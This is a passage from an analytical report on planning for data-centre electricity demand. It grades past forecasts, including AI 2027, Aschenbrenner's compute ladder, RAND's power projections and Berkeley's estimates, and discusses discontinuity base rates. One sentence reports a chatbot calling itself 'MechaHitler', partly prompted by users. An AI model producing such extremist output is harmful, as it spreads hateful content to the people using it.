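The 1,000 TWh figure in the IEA's outlook of 19 November 2026 makes the record harder to follow. It could be an upward revision of 5%, the result of using the Stated Policies Scenario instead of the Base Case, or a rounded number, since Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives it as "approximately 1,000". A numbered revision with a line of explanation would have shown which.

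AI's share of the projected growth may have risen. According to Asianet Newsable, AI-optimised sites account for about 75% of the increase in the November figures. The IEA's slides of June 2026, in which Spencer and colleagues project 40% growth for conventional data centres, imply a share of about 70% for AI-focused sites. If the two scenarios are comparable, consumption at AI sites now rises by about 60 TWh more than before, while conventional sites grow slightly less, so AI would account for all of the extra 50 TWh. The categories and the rounding may differ, so this comparison is only a reason to look more closely.

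The 1,000 TWh entry in the running example's log requires no action because it is a new projection, and the scenario's conditions refer to measured consumption. Authors who adjust their path each time the IEA adjusts its own will end up repeating the IEA's projections after a delay.

### Adaptive policy pathways

In the process described so far, an alarm leads to a revised scenario, but the people using the scenario want to know what to build. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) connects alarms to that choice, using water management in the Dutch Rhine delta as its example. Engineers there can't know how fast the climate will change, but they can work out the conditions under which a given measure stops being good enough.

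The planner starts by listing possible measures and finding the point at which each one fails to meet its goal, which Haasnoot and colleagues call an adaptation tipping point. The planner then uses scenarios to estimate when each measure will reach that point. This "sell-by date" comes early in a fast scenario and late in a slow one. Next, the planner works out which measures could take over and draws the possible sequences as a diagram that resembles a metro map. Finally, the planner chooses indicators and sets triggers early enough to prepare the next measure before the current one fails.

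Take an invented utility whose data centres draw 1 GW at peak. Its grid can handle 3 GW if the data centres agree to cut their use in the worst hours. Beyond that it needs a new transmission line, which takes six years. The utility can find its trigger by dividing 3 GW by the growth expected during those six years:

| Growth in load | Existing grid lasts | Load at which to start the line |
|---|---|---|
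| 8% a year | 14 years | 1.9 GW |
| 14% a year | 8 years | 1.4 GW |
| 20% a year | 6 years | 1.0 GW |

If the load is growing at 20%, the utility has to start today, but at 8% it can wait about eight years. It doesn't have to decide now which scenario is right, but it has to track the growth rate, because a trigger of 1.4 GW is too late if growth turns out to be 20%. The utility can use the cumulative-sum rule to detect faster growth and lower its trigger in response.

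The utility can also shorten the lead time. Suppose three of the six years go to getting permits and land, which cost little compared with construction. If the utility gets them now, it can wait until 1.7 GW to start building, even if growth is 20%. That gives it three more years of readings before it spends most of the money. If growth is only 8%, it loses what it spent on permits.

This approach handles uncertainty about timing much better than a single plan, but it works only if the measures are still available when the trigger comes. A utility that waits to order a gas turbine until the IEA's figure for 2028 confirms fast growth would receive it around 2034, unless the queue for turbines has shortened by then. It might do better to buy a place in the manufacturer's queue now, if it can resell the place later. The map also includes only the measures and tipping points its makers have thought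 of. Somebody has to keep the later options open by holding on to the land and renewing the permits, possibly through a decade when they seem unnecessary.

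## How past dated scenarios have fared

Hardly anyone has checked how often earlier scenarios were right, though a utility choosing between fast and slow ones would want to know. RAND's review of AI forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field has few forecasts whose dates have passed and little independent checking of its influential models. The best-known AI scenarios still have years to run, so any assessment of them is provisional.

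### How to grade a scenario

Graders should copy the claims from the original text before looking up results, because it is easy to read a vague sentence generously once you know what happened. If a claim is too vague to grade, someone has to make it precise while the answer is still unknown. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI. It supplied its own definition, described what would have to happen along the way, and put the chance at around 6%.

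Hindsight is harder to avoid when researchers test a method on past events. Abdelwahed and colleagues also generated shipping scenarios from the state of the world in January 2021. Their Suez Canal set included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers built the software after all these events, so they already knew which kinds of event it would need to cover.

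A scenario's numbers and narrative should be graded separately. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came in late 2022, so he got the event right but the date wrong by well over a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to that later scenario, says Kokotajlo "got it all right" but then lists this and other misses, including a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came.

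The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Either rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how surprising the forecasts were.

For a range, statisticians use an interval score, and lower is better:

> interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the result missed the range

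Here α is the chance that the forecaster left for results outside the range. With an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each terawatt-hour of miss costs as much as ten of width. Suppose two planners give 80% ranges for data-centre electricity use in 2027:

| Result | Score for 600–670 TWh | Score for 500–800 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 640 TWh | 70 | 300 |
| 560 TWh | 470 | 300 |

The confident planner scores much better if right and much worse if wrong. Nobody can score the IEA's range of 700 to 1,250 TWh for 2030 this way, because the agency never gave a probability that the result would fall inside it.

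The pace ratio, which is the progress made divided by the progress forecast, is the useful measure for a trajectory. Assuming steady growth, the IEA's Base Case implied that electricity use would rise by 61 TWh, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 476 TWh in 2025. The IEA's estimate for 2025 was 485 TWh, a rise of 70 TWh, so the pace ratio is 70 ÷ 61, or 1.15. Use was only 2% above the forecast level, but it grew 15% more than forecast. Over one year, the ratio is very sensitive to measurement error. If the 2024 figure was correct but true use in 2025 was up to 10% below or above 485 TWh, the ratio could be anything from 0.35 to 1.9.

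### AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which covers 15 numerical predictions, each with a pace ratio. The group sorted the predictions into categories and took the mean and median across categories, which put progress at between 58% and 66% of the forecast pace, or "roughly 65%".

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
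|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run | Growth during 2025 | Probably none larger than GPT-4.5, released in February |
| Other measures of compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

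Scores on the coding test rose 2.5 points against a forecast of 13, a pace of 0.19, which is the lowest in the table that we can calculate. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, a gain of nine of the 13 points, about half a year late. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. Reaching $500 billion took two months in the scenario and six in reality, a pace of one third.

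The scenario's revenue and valuation forecasts have continued to diverge from reported figures, in opposite directions. The scenario forecast that the leading company would have $55 billion of annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $70 billion. Bloomberg reported the same month that the company was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

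The headline figure of 65% is probably the wrong one for planning infrastructure. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and averaging over individual predictions gives a higher pace, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because it mainly wants to know how capable AI will become and didn't want compute to dominate the result. For a memory maker, the compute predictions matter most. But they cover only one year, so they only weakly support the group's forecast of 435 GW by 2030.

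Two of the other grades depended on which comparison the graders used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long the tasks take a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasting group's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error. I would use the published graph because that's what readers saw, though the model's path is better evidence about the reasoning behind the forecast.

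The second case concerns uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about as high as it had originally thought uplift was at the start of the year. It explained to a reader that it had lowered its estimate for early 2025 because of a METR study published after the scenario. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters attributed the very low grade of 17% mostly to this revision.

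For example, suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and researchers later conclude that it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, progress was 0.05 out of the predicted 0.30, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected starting point of 1.05, it was 0.20, or 67%. Both numbers are legitimate, because the first reflects how far uplift is behind the scenario and the second reflects how fast it is rising.

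In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its assessment to 70–90% of the forecast pace, but it had also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the coding test, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the leading Chinese company's compute budget, for lack of data. Removing a pace of 0.19 raises the average even if nothing else has changed, while removing compute predictions that were on pace may lower it. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show how much progress sped up between February and August.

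By November the group thought real progress was ahead of the scenario in one respect, how much AI was speeding up research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, they calculate, the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the five-month figure is less exact than it looks. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but still gave their main forecast, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, less than a 50% chance.

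The scenario was roughly right about AI agents, which were impressive but unreliable. It was less accurate about competition. It gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, which the group now estimates at zero to two months. It also described China consolidating its AI projects under the state in mid-2026, but the group sees no sign that this has happened.

### Grading your own forecasts

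Most of this grading comes from the people who wrote the scenario. They decide which sentences count as predictions, how to combine the results, and when a prediction is too old to include. They also judge the doubtful cases. For example, the scenario predicted that deployed AI systems would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 unless users provoked them. A chatbot later called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed, and the graders left open whether the prediction had failed.

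The AI Futures Project's grades of its own scenario are not necessarily too generous. The group chose the less favourable average, and an outsider's estimate was higher. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario six months after publication, a pace of roughly 83%. The AI Futures Project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. It would be better for an outsider to choose the claims and the averaging rule at publication, when neither side knows whom the choices will favour.

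Ordinary forecasts of the same quantities give another baseline for judging a scenario. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence found the same pattern in her own predictions, which were too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give more aggressive benchmark forecasts. AI 2027's miss on the coding test was therefore common, and its revenue forecast was better than most.

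### Aschenbrenner's ladder

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that training compute would keep growing about tenfold every two years and calculated what the largest training cluster would need at that rate.

| Year | Size in H100 equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
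| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

*Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected a 1 GW training cluster for about 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW, and Epoch's later figure was 1,246 MW of IT power. Aschenbrenner labelled all his numbers rough, so the projection is a clear hit.

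But his accurate forecast for 2026 is weaker evidence for his growth rate than it seems. He projected that power would grow 100-fold, from 10 MW in 2022 to 1 GW in 2026. The forum estimates mentioned earlier put the largest training system at 22 MW in 2022 and 900 MW in 2026, which is about 41-fold growth. His 2026 figure was close partly because his starting figure was too low. The 2026 figure was also partly foreseeable when he wrote. Amazon had already bought a data-centre campus with 1 GW of power, and he mentions a rumoured 1 GW cluster in Kuwait.

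The growth rate matters much more for the later steps. Starting from 946 MW in 2026:

| Assumed growth | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times a year, the past trend for training runs | 4.6 GW | 22 GW |
| Doubling every ten months, the recent trend for the largest site | 5.0 GW | 26 GW |
| Tenfold every two years, Aschenbrenner's ladder | 9.5 GW | 95 GW |

The first growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw only 4–16 GW. Power demand grows more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient and companies train for longer. Aschenbrenner expected only limited gains in efficiency.

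Some announced sites come close to the 10 GW step for 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists Meta's Hyperion at a planned 7.5 GW and Stargate UAE at an eventual 5 GW, of which the developers planned only 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026. But on Epoch AI's list, the largest site by planned size reaches about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. Even at the fastest building pace so far, a developer would have to begin a 10 GW site around the end of 2026 to meet the 2028 step.

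The 2030 step, a 100 GW cluster, depends on things that building Colossus 2 did not require. It would use more than 20% of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner saw that power would be the main constraint, and argued that gas could supply enough of it. By his account, about 1,200 new wells would provide the fuel, and developers could build efficient gas plants in about two years. But the wait for a turbine alone is now around five years, too long for a cluster due in 2030.

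His spending figures have held up better than his revenue figures. He guessed that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, and the leading data-centre companies announced $715 billion of capital spending, though not all of it is for AI. He also thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* judged AI revenue to be well behind that, since even a generous estimate from March 2026 was about $60 billion. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has risen a lot since then, but no single company is reported to have reached $100 billion from AI.

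### RAND's power projection

In January 2025 RAND published a projection of the power AI data centres would need worldwide. Its newsletter, *Policy Currents* (2025), gives 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. RAND qualifies each figure with "could", and the projection applies only if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially.

So far the forecast totals look too low, if anything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, expected about 21 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's chip-based estimate for the end of that year was about 30 GW. Reaching 68 GW by the end of 2027 would take growth of 51% a year from there, close to the 50% growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres in 2025. Reaching 327 GW by the end of 2030 would then take 69% a year. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion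 for AI* (2026) cites slow permits, grid connections and transmission lines as reasons new American capacity may not arrive in time.

A different estimate of AI power could change the verdict on RAND's projection. S&P Global reports an estimate of about 5 GW for AI in the United States in August 2025, from Epoch AI and EPRI, the power industry's research institute. If the world had 30 GW four months later, the American share would be around a sixth, which is implausibly low given that the biggest AI companies do most of their building there. The two estimates must measure different things. RAND's projection needed to specify which estimate it should be judged against.

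RAND was too cautious about single sites. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports RAND's projection that one training site might need as much as 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030. Colossus 2 reached about 1 GW two years earlier than that. This matched Aschenbrenner's forecast, although RAND's 8 GW for 2030 may well prove much closer than his 100 GW.

### The internet and the coal

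Forecasters have also overestimated how much electricity computing would use. *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming*, a 1999 *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, argued that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the total for all computers and chip-making was 13%. Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade.

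Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate for the internet and found it about eight times too high. Their corrected figure was roughly 1% of American electricity. One reason for the error was that Huber and Mills assumed a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when an ordinary computer and monitor drew less than 200. At the end of the decade, demand was far below the projection. Koomey later estimated that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010.

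The starting figure was bad, but the growth forecast would have failed anyway because it ignored efficiency. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, by Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020), shows that compute instances, roughly the separate virtual computers that data centres run, grew about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018. Electricity use rose by only 6% over the same period, from 194 to 205 TWh. With no gain in efficiency, it would have reached about 1,260 TWh in 2018.

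Most of the saving came from the servers. Operators learned to run several virtual computers on one machine, so the average server hosted more than five times as many instances. Each server also needed about a quarter as much electricity for a given computation. Companies also moved work from their own small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which had much less cooling overhead. The small server rooms ran 79% of instances in 2010, but by 2018 the cloud data centres ran 89%.

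Efficiency gains did not hold down data centres' electricity use for much longer. At the rate of growth from 2010 to 2018, data centres would have used about 214 TWh in 2024. The IEA's figure for 2024 is 415 TWh. The two counts differ in method, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Masanet and colleagues had thought the remaining efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of instances, and had urged governments to prepare for what came after it.

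AI forecasters have also misjudged gains in efficiency. In the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes a retrospective on earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and according to the retrospective the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual rate compounds to about a fourfold improvement, while a 200% rate compounds to more than 200-fold.

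### Whether scenarios improve judgement

A scenario that turns out wrong can still have been worth writing if it helped the people who worked on it make better decisions. Wack believed this was true of Shell's scenarios, and psychologists have since tried to test the idea.

People who give a range for an uncertain quantity usually make it too narrow. Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that working with scenarios could shift or widen these ranges, which should help an overconfident planner. But under the interval score, a wider range is better only if the old one would have missed too often, and the experiments didn't check the ranges against real outcomes.

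*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by Philip Tetlock, reports that working through scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates. Tetlock asked experts how likely various political futures were, such as Quebec leaving Canada, before and after they worked through scenarios of how each could come about. Afterwards they rated almost every outcome more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the flexible, many-sided thinkers who otherwise forecast best, presumably because they found it easiest to imagine each scenario.

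The same thing could easily happen with the running example. A planner might start by giving electricity use above 1,250 TWh in 2030 a 15% chance. After a workshop on AI agents, video, robots and government projects, the planner gives each of these routes to that level about 9%, and the total rises to 36%, though nothing has happened in the world to justify the increase. The simplest protection is to make the probabilities of all the ranges add up to 100%, so that raising one means lowering another.

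Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different bias, called framing, in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). People often choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. In an experiment with 252 management students, those who used scenario planning were less affected by framing, and scenario planning improved the quality of decisions more than conventional planning tools did. That is encouraging, but students working on a case for an afternoon have no career or budget at stake, and they never learn how their decision would have turned out.

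Reviews of the wider literature have not settled whether scenario planning works. In *Types of Scenario Planning and Their Effectiveness* (2023), Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette reviewed earlier reviews and found that researchers use the term for quite different activities and that evidence on how well any of them work is limited. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who have good reason to favor scenario planning, say the evidence that it counters bias is mixed.

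A company that uses scenarios could collect better evidence itself. Each participant would write down an 80% range for data-centre electricity use in 2027 and in 2030, once before the workshop and once after. When the IEA publishes its figures, the company could compare the interval scores of the two sets. This would take about ten minutes per person and a wait of a little over four years.

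## What counts as a discontinuity, and how often one occurs

In most of the misses in the previous section, events went the expected way but faster or slower than forecast. People use "discontinuity" for something more serious, but they mean several different things by it, and a planner should respond to each differently.

### Jumps, trend breaks and structural discontinuities

Suppose the IEA's figure for 2027 is 700 TWh, when the running example implied 635. These invented figures show three ways events could continue:

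| What happened in 2027 | 2027 (TWh) | 2028 (TWh) | 2029 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual (the scenario's path) | 635 | 726 | 830 |
| A passing surprise | 700 | 726 | 830 |
| A jump above trend | 700 | 801 | 916 |
| A trend break | 700 | 881 | 1,110 |

A passing surprise leaves the trend intact, so the next reading is back on the old path. After a jump, the quantity stays higher but grows at its old rate, here 14.4% a year. In a trend break, the growth rate changes to a new value, here 26%, and stays there. All three look the same in 2027. In 2028 the jump and the trend break are only 10% apart, about the size of the measurement error assumed earlier, so the planner may have to wait for the 2029 figure to tell them apart.

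A structural discontinuity is a change to which variables matter or how they are related, and it may not show up in the total. If a lot of AI work moved from data centres into phones and cars, data-centre electricity demand could stay on the scenario's path but no longer indicate how much AI people use. Such a change can also be slow, with several unremarkable trends combining over a decade until the old description of the system no longer fits.

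Economists make a similar distinction. *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (Hendry, 2011) distinguishes between ordinary random variation, unexpected outliers, and unanticipated shifts. A shift is often easy to model after it happens, which makes it look more foreseeable than it was.

### Discontinuities in scenario studies

Writers on global scenarios usually reserve "discontinuity" for structural change. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), an article about social and environmental scenarios, defines it as a significant shift in a system's structure and dynamics, and excludes disturbances after which the system returns to its earlier course.

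Many scenario studies leave discontinuities out. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) summarises Philip van Notten and colleagues' 2005 comparison of 22 studies. Eleven of the studies did not address discontinuities. Of the eleven that did, ten came from group discussion and qualitative judgement, and none of the studies built on a computer model included one. The sample is small, but a US national security commission found much the same in 1999, when it examined 20 scenario studies and concluded that nearly all their content extrapolated current concerns.

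Scenario writers sometimes leave discontinuities out deliberately. According to *Global Discontinuity*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from its emissions scenarios in the early 2000s. In *Excluded futures* (2020), Raskin and Swart call this a "continuity bias" and blame it on political pressure and on models fitted to gradual trends. They are not neutral, since they are defending scenarios of collapse and transformation that Raskin helped to write in the 1990s. Including a collapse in a set of scenarios also doesn't ensure that it is the right one.

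These reviews count how often planners write about discontinuities, not how often discontinuities happen. Van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, cautions against concluding from a run of recent shocks that shocks have become more common. He points out that 25 years earlier, few Europeans would have predicted the collapse of communism or the single currency.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has tried to count jumps in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once:

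> size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

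For a quantity that grows by a percentage, the calculation uses logarithms. Data-centre electricity use had grown by about 10% a year over the previous decade when it rose from 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025:

> ln(485 ÷ 415) ÷ ln(1.10) = 1.6 years of progress in one year

The boom therefore counts as a jump of about eight months. A ten-year jump would have required use in 2025 to reach 1,184 TWh, more than all the data centres standing in late 2026 would use if they ran at full load all year. For training compute, which grows at least fourfold a year, a ten-year jump would mean a model trained with about a million times more computation than expected. The faster a quantity already grows, the larger a change must be to count as a ten-year jump. AI infrastructure grows so fast that the whole industry could change without one.

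The result also depends on the shape the researcher assumes for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that faster curve.

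### What the AI Impacts survey found

AI Impacts applied this measure to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, including bridges, explosives, chess programs and the speed of crossing the Atlantic:

| Result | Number of trends | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one jump of more than 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least one jump of more than 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least one jump of more than 100 years from a clear earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

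The last row matters most, because a record can easily look a century ahead of the trend when the earlier data are sparse. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if it clearly falls outside any plausible continuation of the trend, judging this by eye. Only ten events in the survey produced a large, robust jump, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the Pyramid of Djoser.

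These percentages are too high to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Its request for help, quoted in Nuño Sempere's independent investigation *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, mentions a list of technologies that other people had already called discontinuous. AI Impacts also offered a bounty for further suggestions, and it describes its result as a loose upper bound. There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because the researchers examined some trends over only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

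The 38 trends are also far from independent. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Choosing another measure can make a jump disappear. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive but no clear jump in energy per dollar.

Someone planning for 2030 needs a yearly rate of jumps more than the chance that a trend has ever had one. The survey gives an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or 0.4% for one trend over the four years from 2027 to 2030. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower rate, about 0.02% a year, because a few trends contribute thousands of early years with poor data. Both rates come from a sample with very few measures of whole industries, which limits their use as base rates for planning. Jumps were most common in the features of individual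 products, such as the size of a ship, at 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Data-centre electricity use is a total over thousands of sites, so it is probably among the trends with fewer jumps.

Changes in growth rate look more common. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, after new ceramic materials appeared in 1986 and 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace suggests that a jump is therefore a sign of further fast progress, but says this quick observation needs checking. The sample also exaggerates the link, because AI Impacts looked for jumps and so was less likely to include a trend whose growth rate had changed without one.

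Some of the largest jumps came from steady progress that was missing from the record. When Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic nonstop in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. A forecaster who followed only ships would have been surprised by the jump, but could have seen it coming by also following the range and speed of aircraft.

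The survey can't count structural discontinuities because it needs a measure that means the same thing before and after the event. The computing cases below include one structural discontinuity and other changes that are easier to measure.

### The clock speeds that never arrived

Around 2000, people usually measured a computer's speed by its processor's clock rate, the number of steps the chip takes each second. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) set out what chip makers expected over the next 15 years, as agreed by experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. According to its foreword, the roadmap predicts the industry's main trends, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast rather than a list of targets.

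*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the roadmap's projections that chips would run at 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. In 2016, ordinary desktop processors ran at about 4 GHz, a seventh of the projected speed.

The projection relied on a relationship that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues had described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of its voltage times its clock rate. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor, the clock can run *k* times faster:

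> power per transistor ∝ (1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k²

Each transistor also takes up 1/*k*² of its former area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Chip makers could raise the clock rate each generation without making the chip hotter.

By the early 2000s, chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors had begun to leak current even when switched off. At constant voltage, power per transistor changes by a factor of (1/*k*) × 1 × *k* = 1, so it stays the same. The transistor's area still shrinks, so power per square millimetre rises by *k*². With a typical *k* of 1.4, it doubles every generation.

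A structural discontinuity caused a trend break in clock rates. Smaller transistors no longer meant faster clocks, and power became the main limit on speed. A planner who counted transistors would have missed the change, because transistors kept shrinking. Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. Software that could split its work into many parallel calculations benefited most, which favoured the accelerators that AI now runs on.

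The failure was hard to see in the clock rate. The roadmap projected that chips and their links to the circuit board would both run at 4.0 GHz in 2004 and 5.2 GHz in 2005. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, only 5% below the projection. A planner checking the roadmap that month would have judged it accurate. But Intel had already cancelled the Pentium 4's successor in May and a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October, both largely because of heat. A year later the top speed was still 3.8 GHz, and the roadmap's projection was 36% too high.

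An earlier warning came in February 2001, when Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, pointed out that if power density kept rising at the same rate, chips would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and of the sun's surface by 2015. Nobody could sell such a chip, so either power density or the design trends behind it had to change. The ITRS included a figure on how a "power gap" would affect what designers could put on a chip. Kahng also plots clock-rate scenarios with and without design innovation, and with innovation the rate doubles every two years. By 2013 the roadmap's growth rate for clock speed had fallen to 4% a year.

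### Berkeley's flat line

The 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that American data centres had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and projected about 73 TWh for 2020, or growth of 0.7% a year. The projection was reasonable at the time, because consumption had risen by just 4% between 2010 and 2014. Efficiency gains had kept growth low, just as they had made the forecasts of the 1990s too high.

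The laboratory's next full report, published in December 2024, puts consumption at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. If consumption grew at a constant rate between 2018 and 2023, it was about 106 TWh in 2020, or 45% above the projection. The projection's actual error was larger, because the new report also lowered the estimate for 2014 from 70 to 58 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues date the renewed growth to 2017, when operators began adding servers faster and AI servers became numerous enough to affect the total.

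AI caused only part of the increase. According to the 2024 report, AI servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and a little over 40 TWh in 2023. That growth is well under half of the total increase, even before counting cooling. Ordinary cloud computing also grew, and the easiest energy savings had run out.

Electricity use therefore had a trend break but no convincing jump. Applied mechanically, AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 32 years for the rise from 60 to 76 TWh in two years, compared with the projected growth of 0.7% a year. But almost any increase looks enormous when the earlier growth rate is close to zero, and a few flat years after rapid growth hardly make a well-established trend. There was arguably also a structural discontinuity, because an analyst now has to model AI servers separately to explain the total.

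The 2016 scenarios barely covered growth in demand. Besides the central projection, Shehabi and colleagues explored better management, more efficient equipment and a faster move to large data centres, all of which lowered consumption, by up to 45% in 2020. The only line above the central one showed consumption of about 200 TWh if efficiency had stopped improving in 2010, and they included it to show how much had already been saved. A utility that prepared for every future in the set would therefore still have been preparing for flat or falling demand.

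The break first appeared in the laboratory's figures about seven years after it began, partly because the laboratory published no full update in between. But more frequent estimates might not have settled the matter. The estimate by Masanet and colleagues described earlier, published in February 2020, showed world consumption rising by only 6% between 2010 and 2018. According to the later Berkeley figures, American consumption rose by 31% between 2014 and 2018. The two studies cover different areas and use different methods, but a careful reader in 2020 had good reason to think the plateau was continuing.

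Chip sales were an earlier hint. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $0.8 billion to $2.9 billion in the two financial years ending in January 2019. That growth would have justified adding a scenario with more accelerators, though it did not prove a break in electricity use, because the revenue was still small compared with the whole server market.

### An acceleration dated after the fact

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each AI model's results on many tests into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score over time and found that the slope increased around April 2024. After that date the best score rose about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before.

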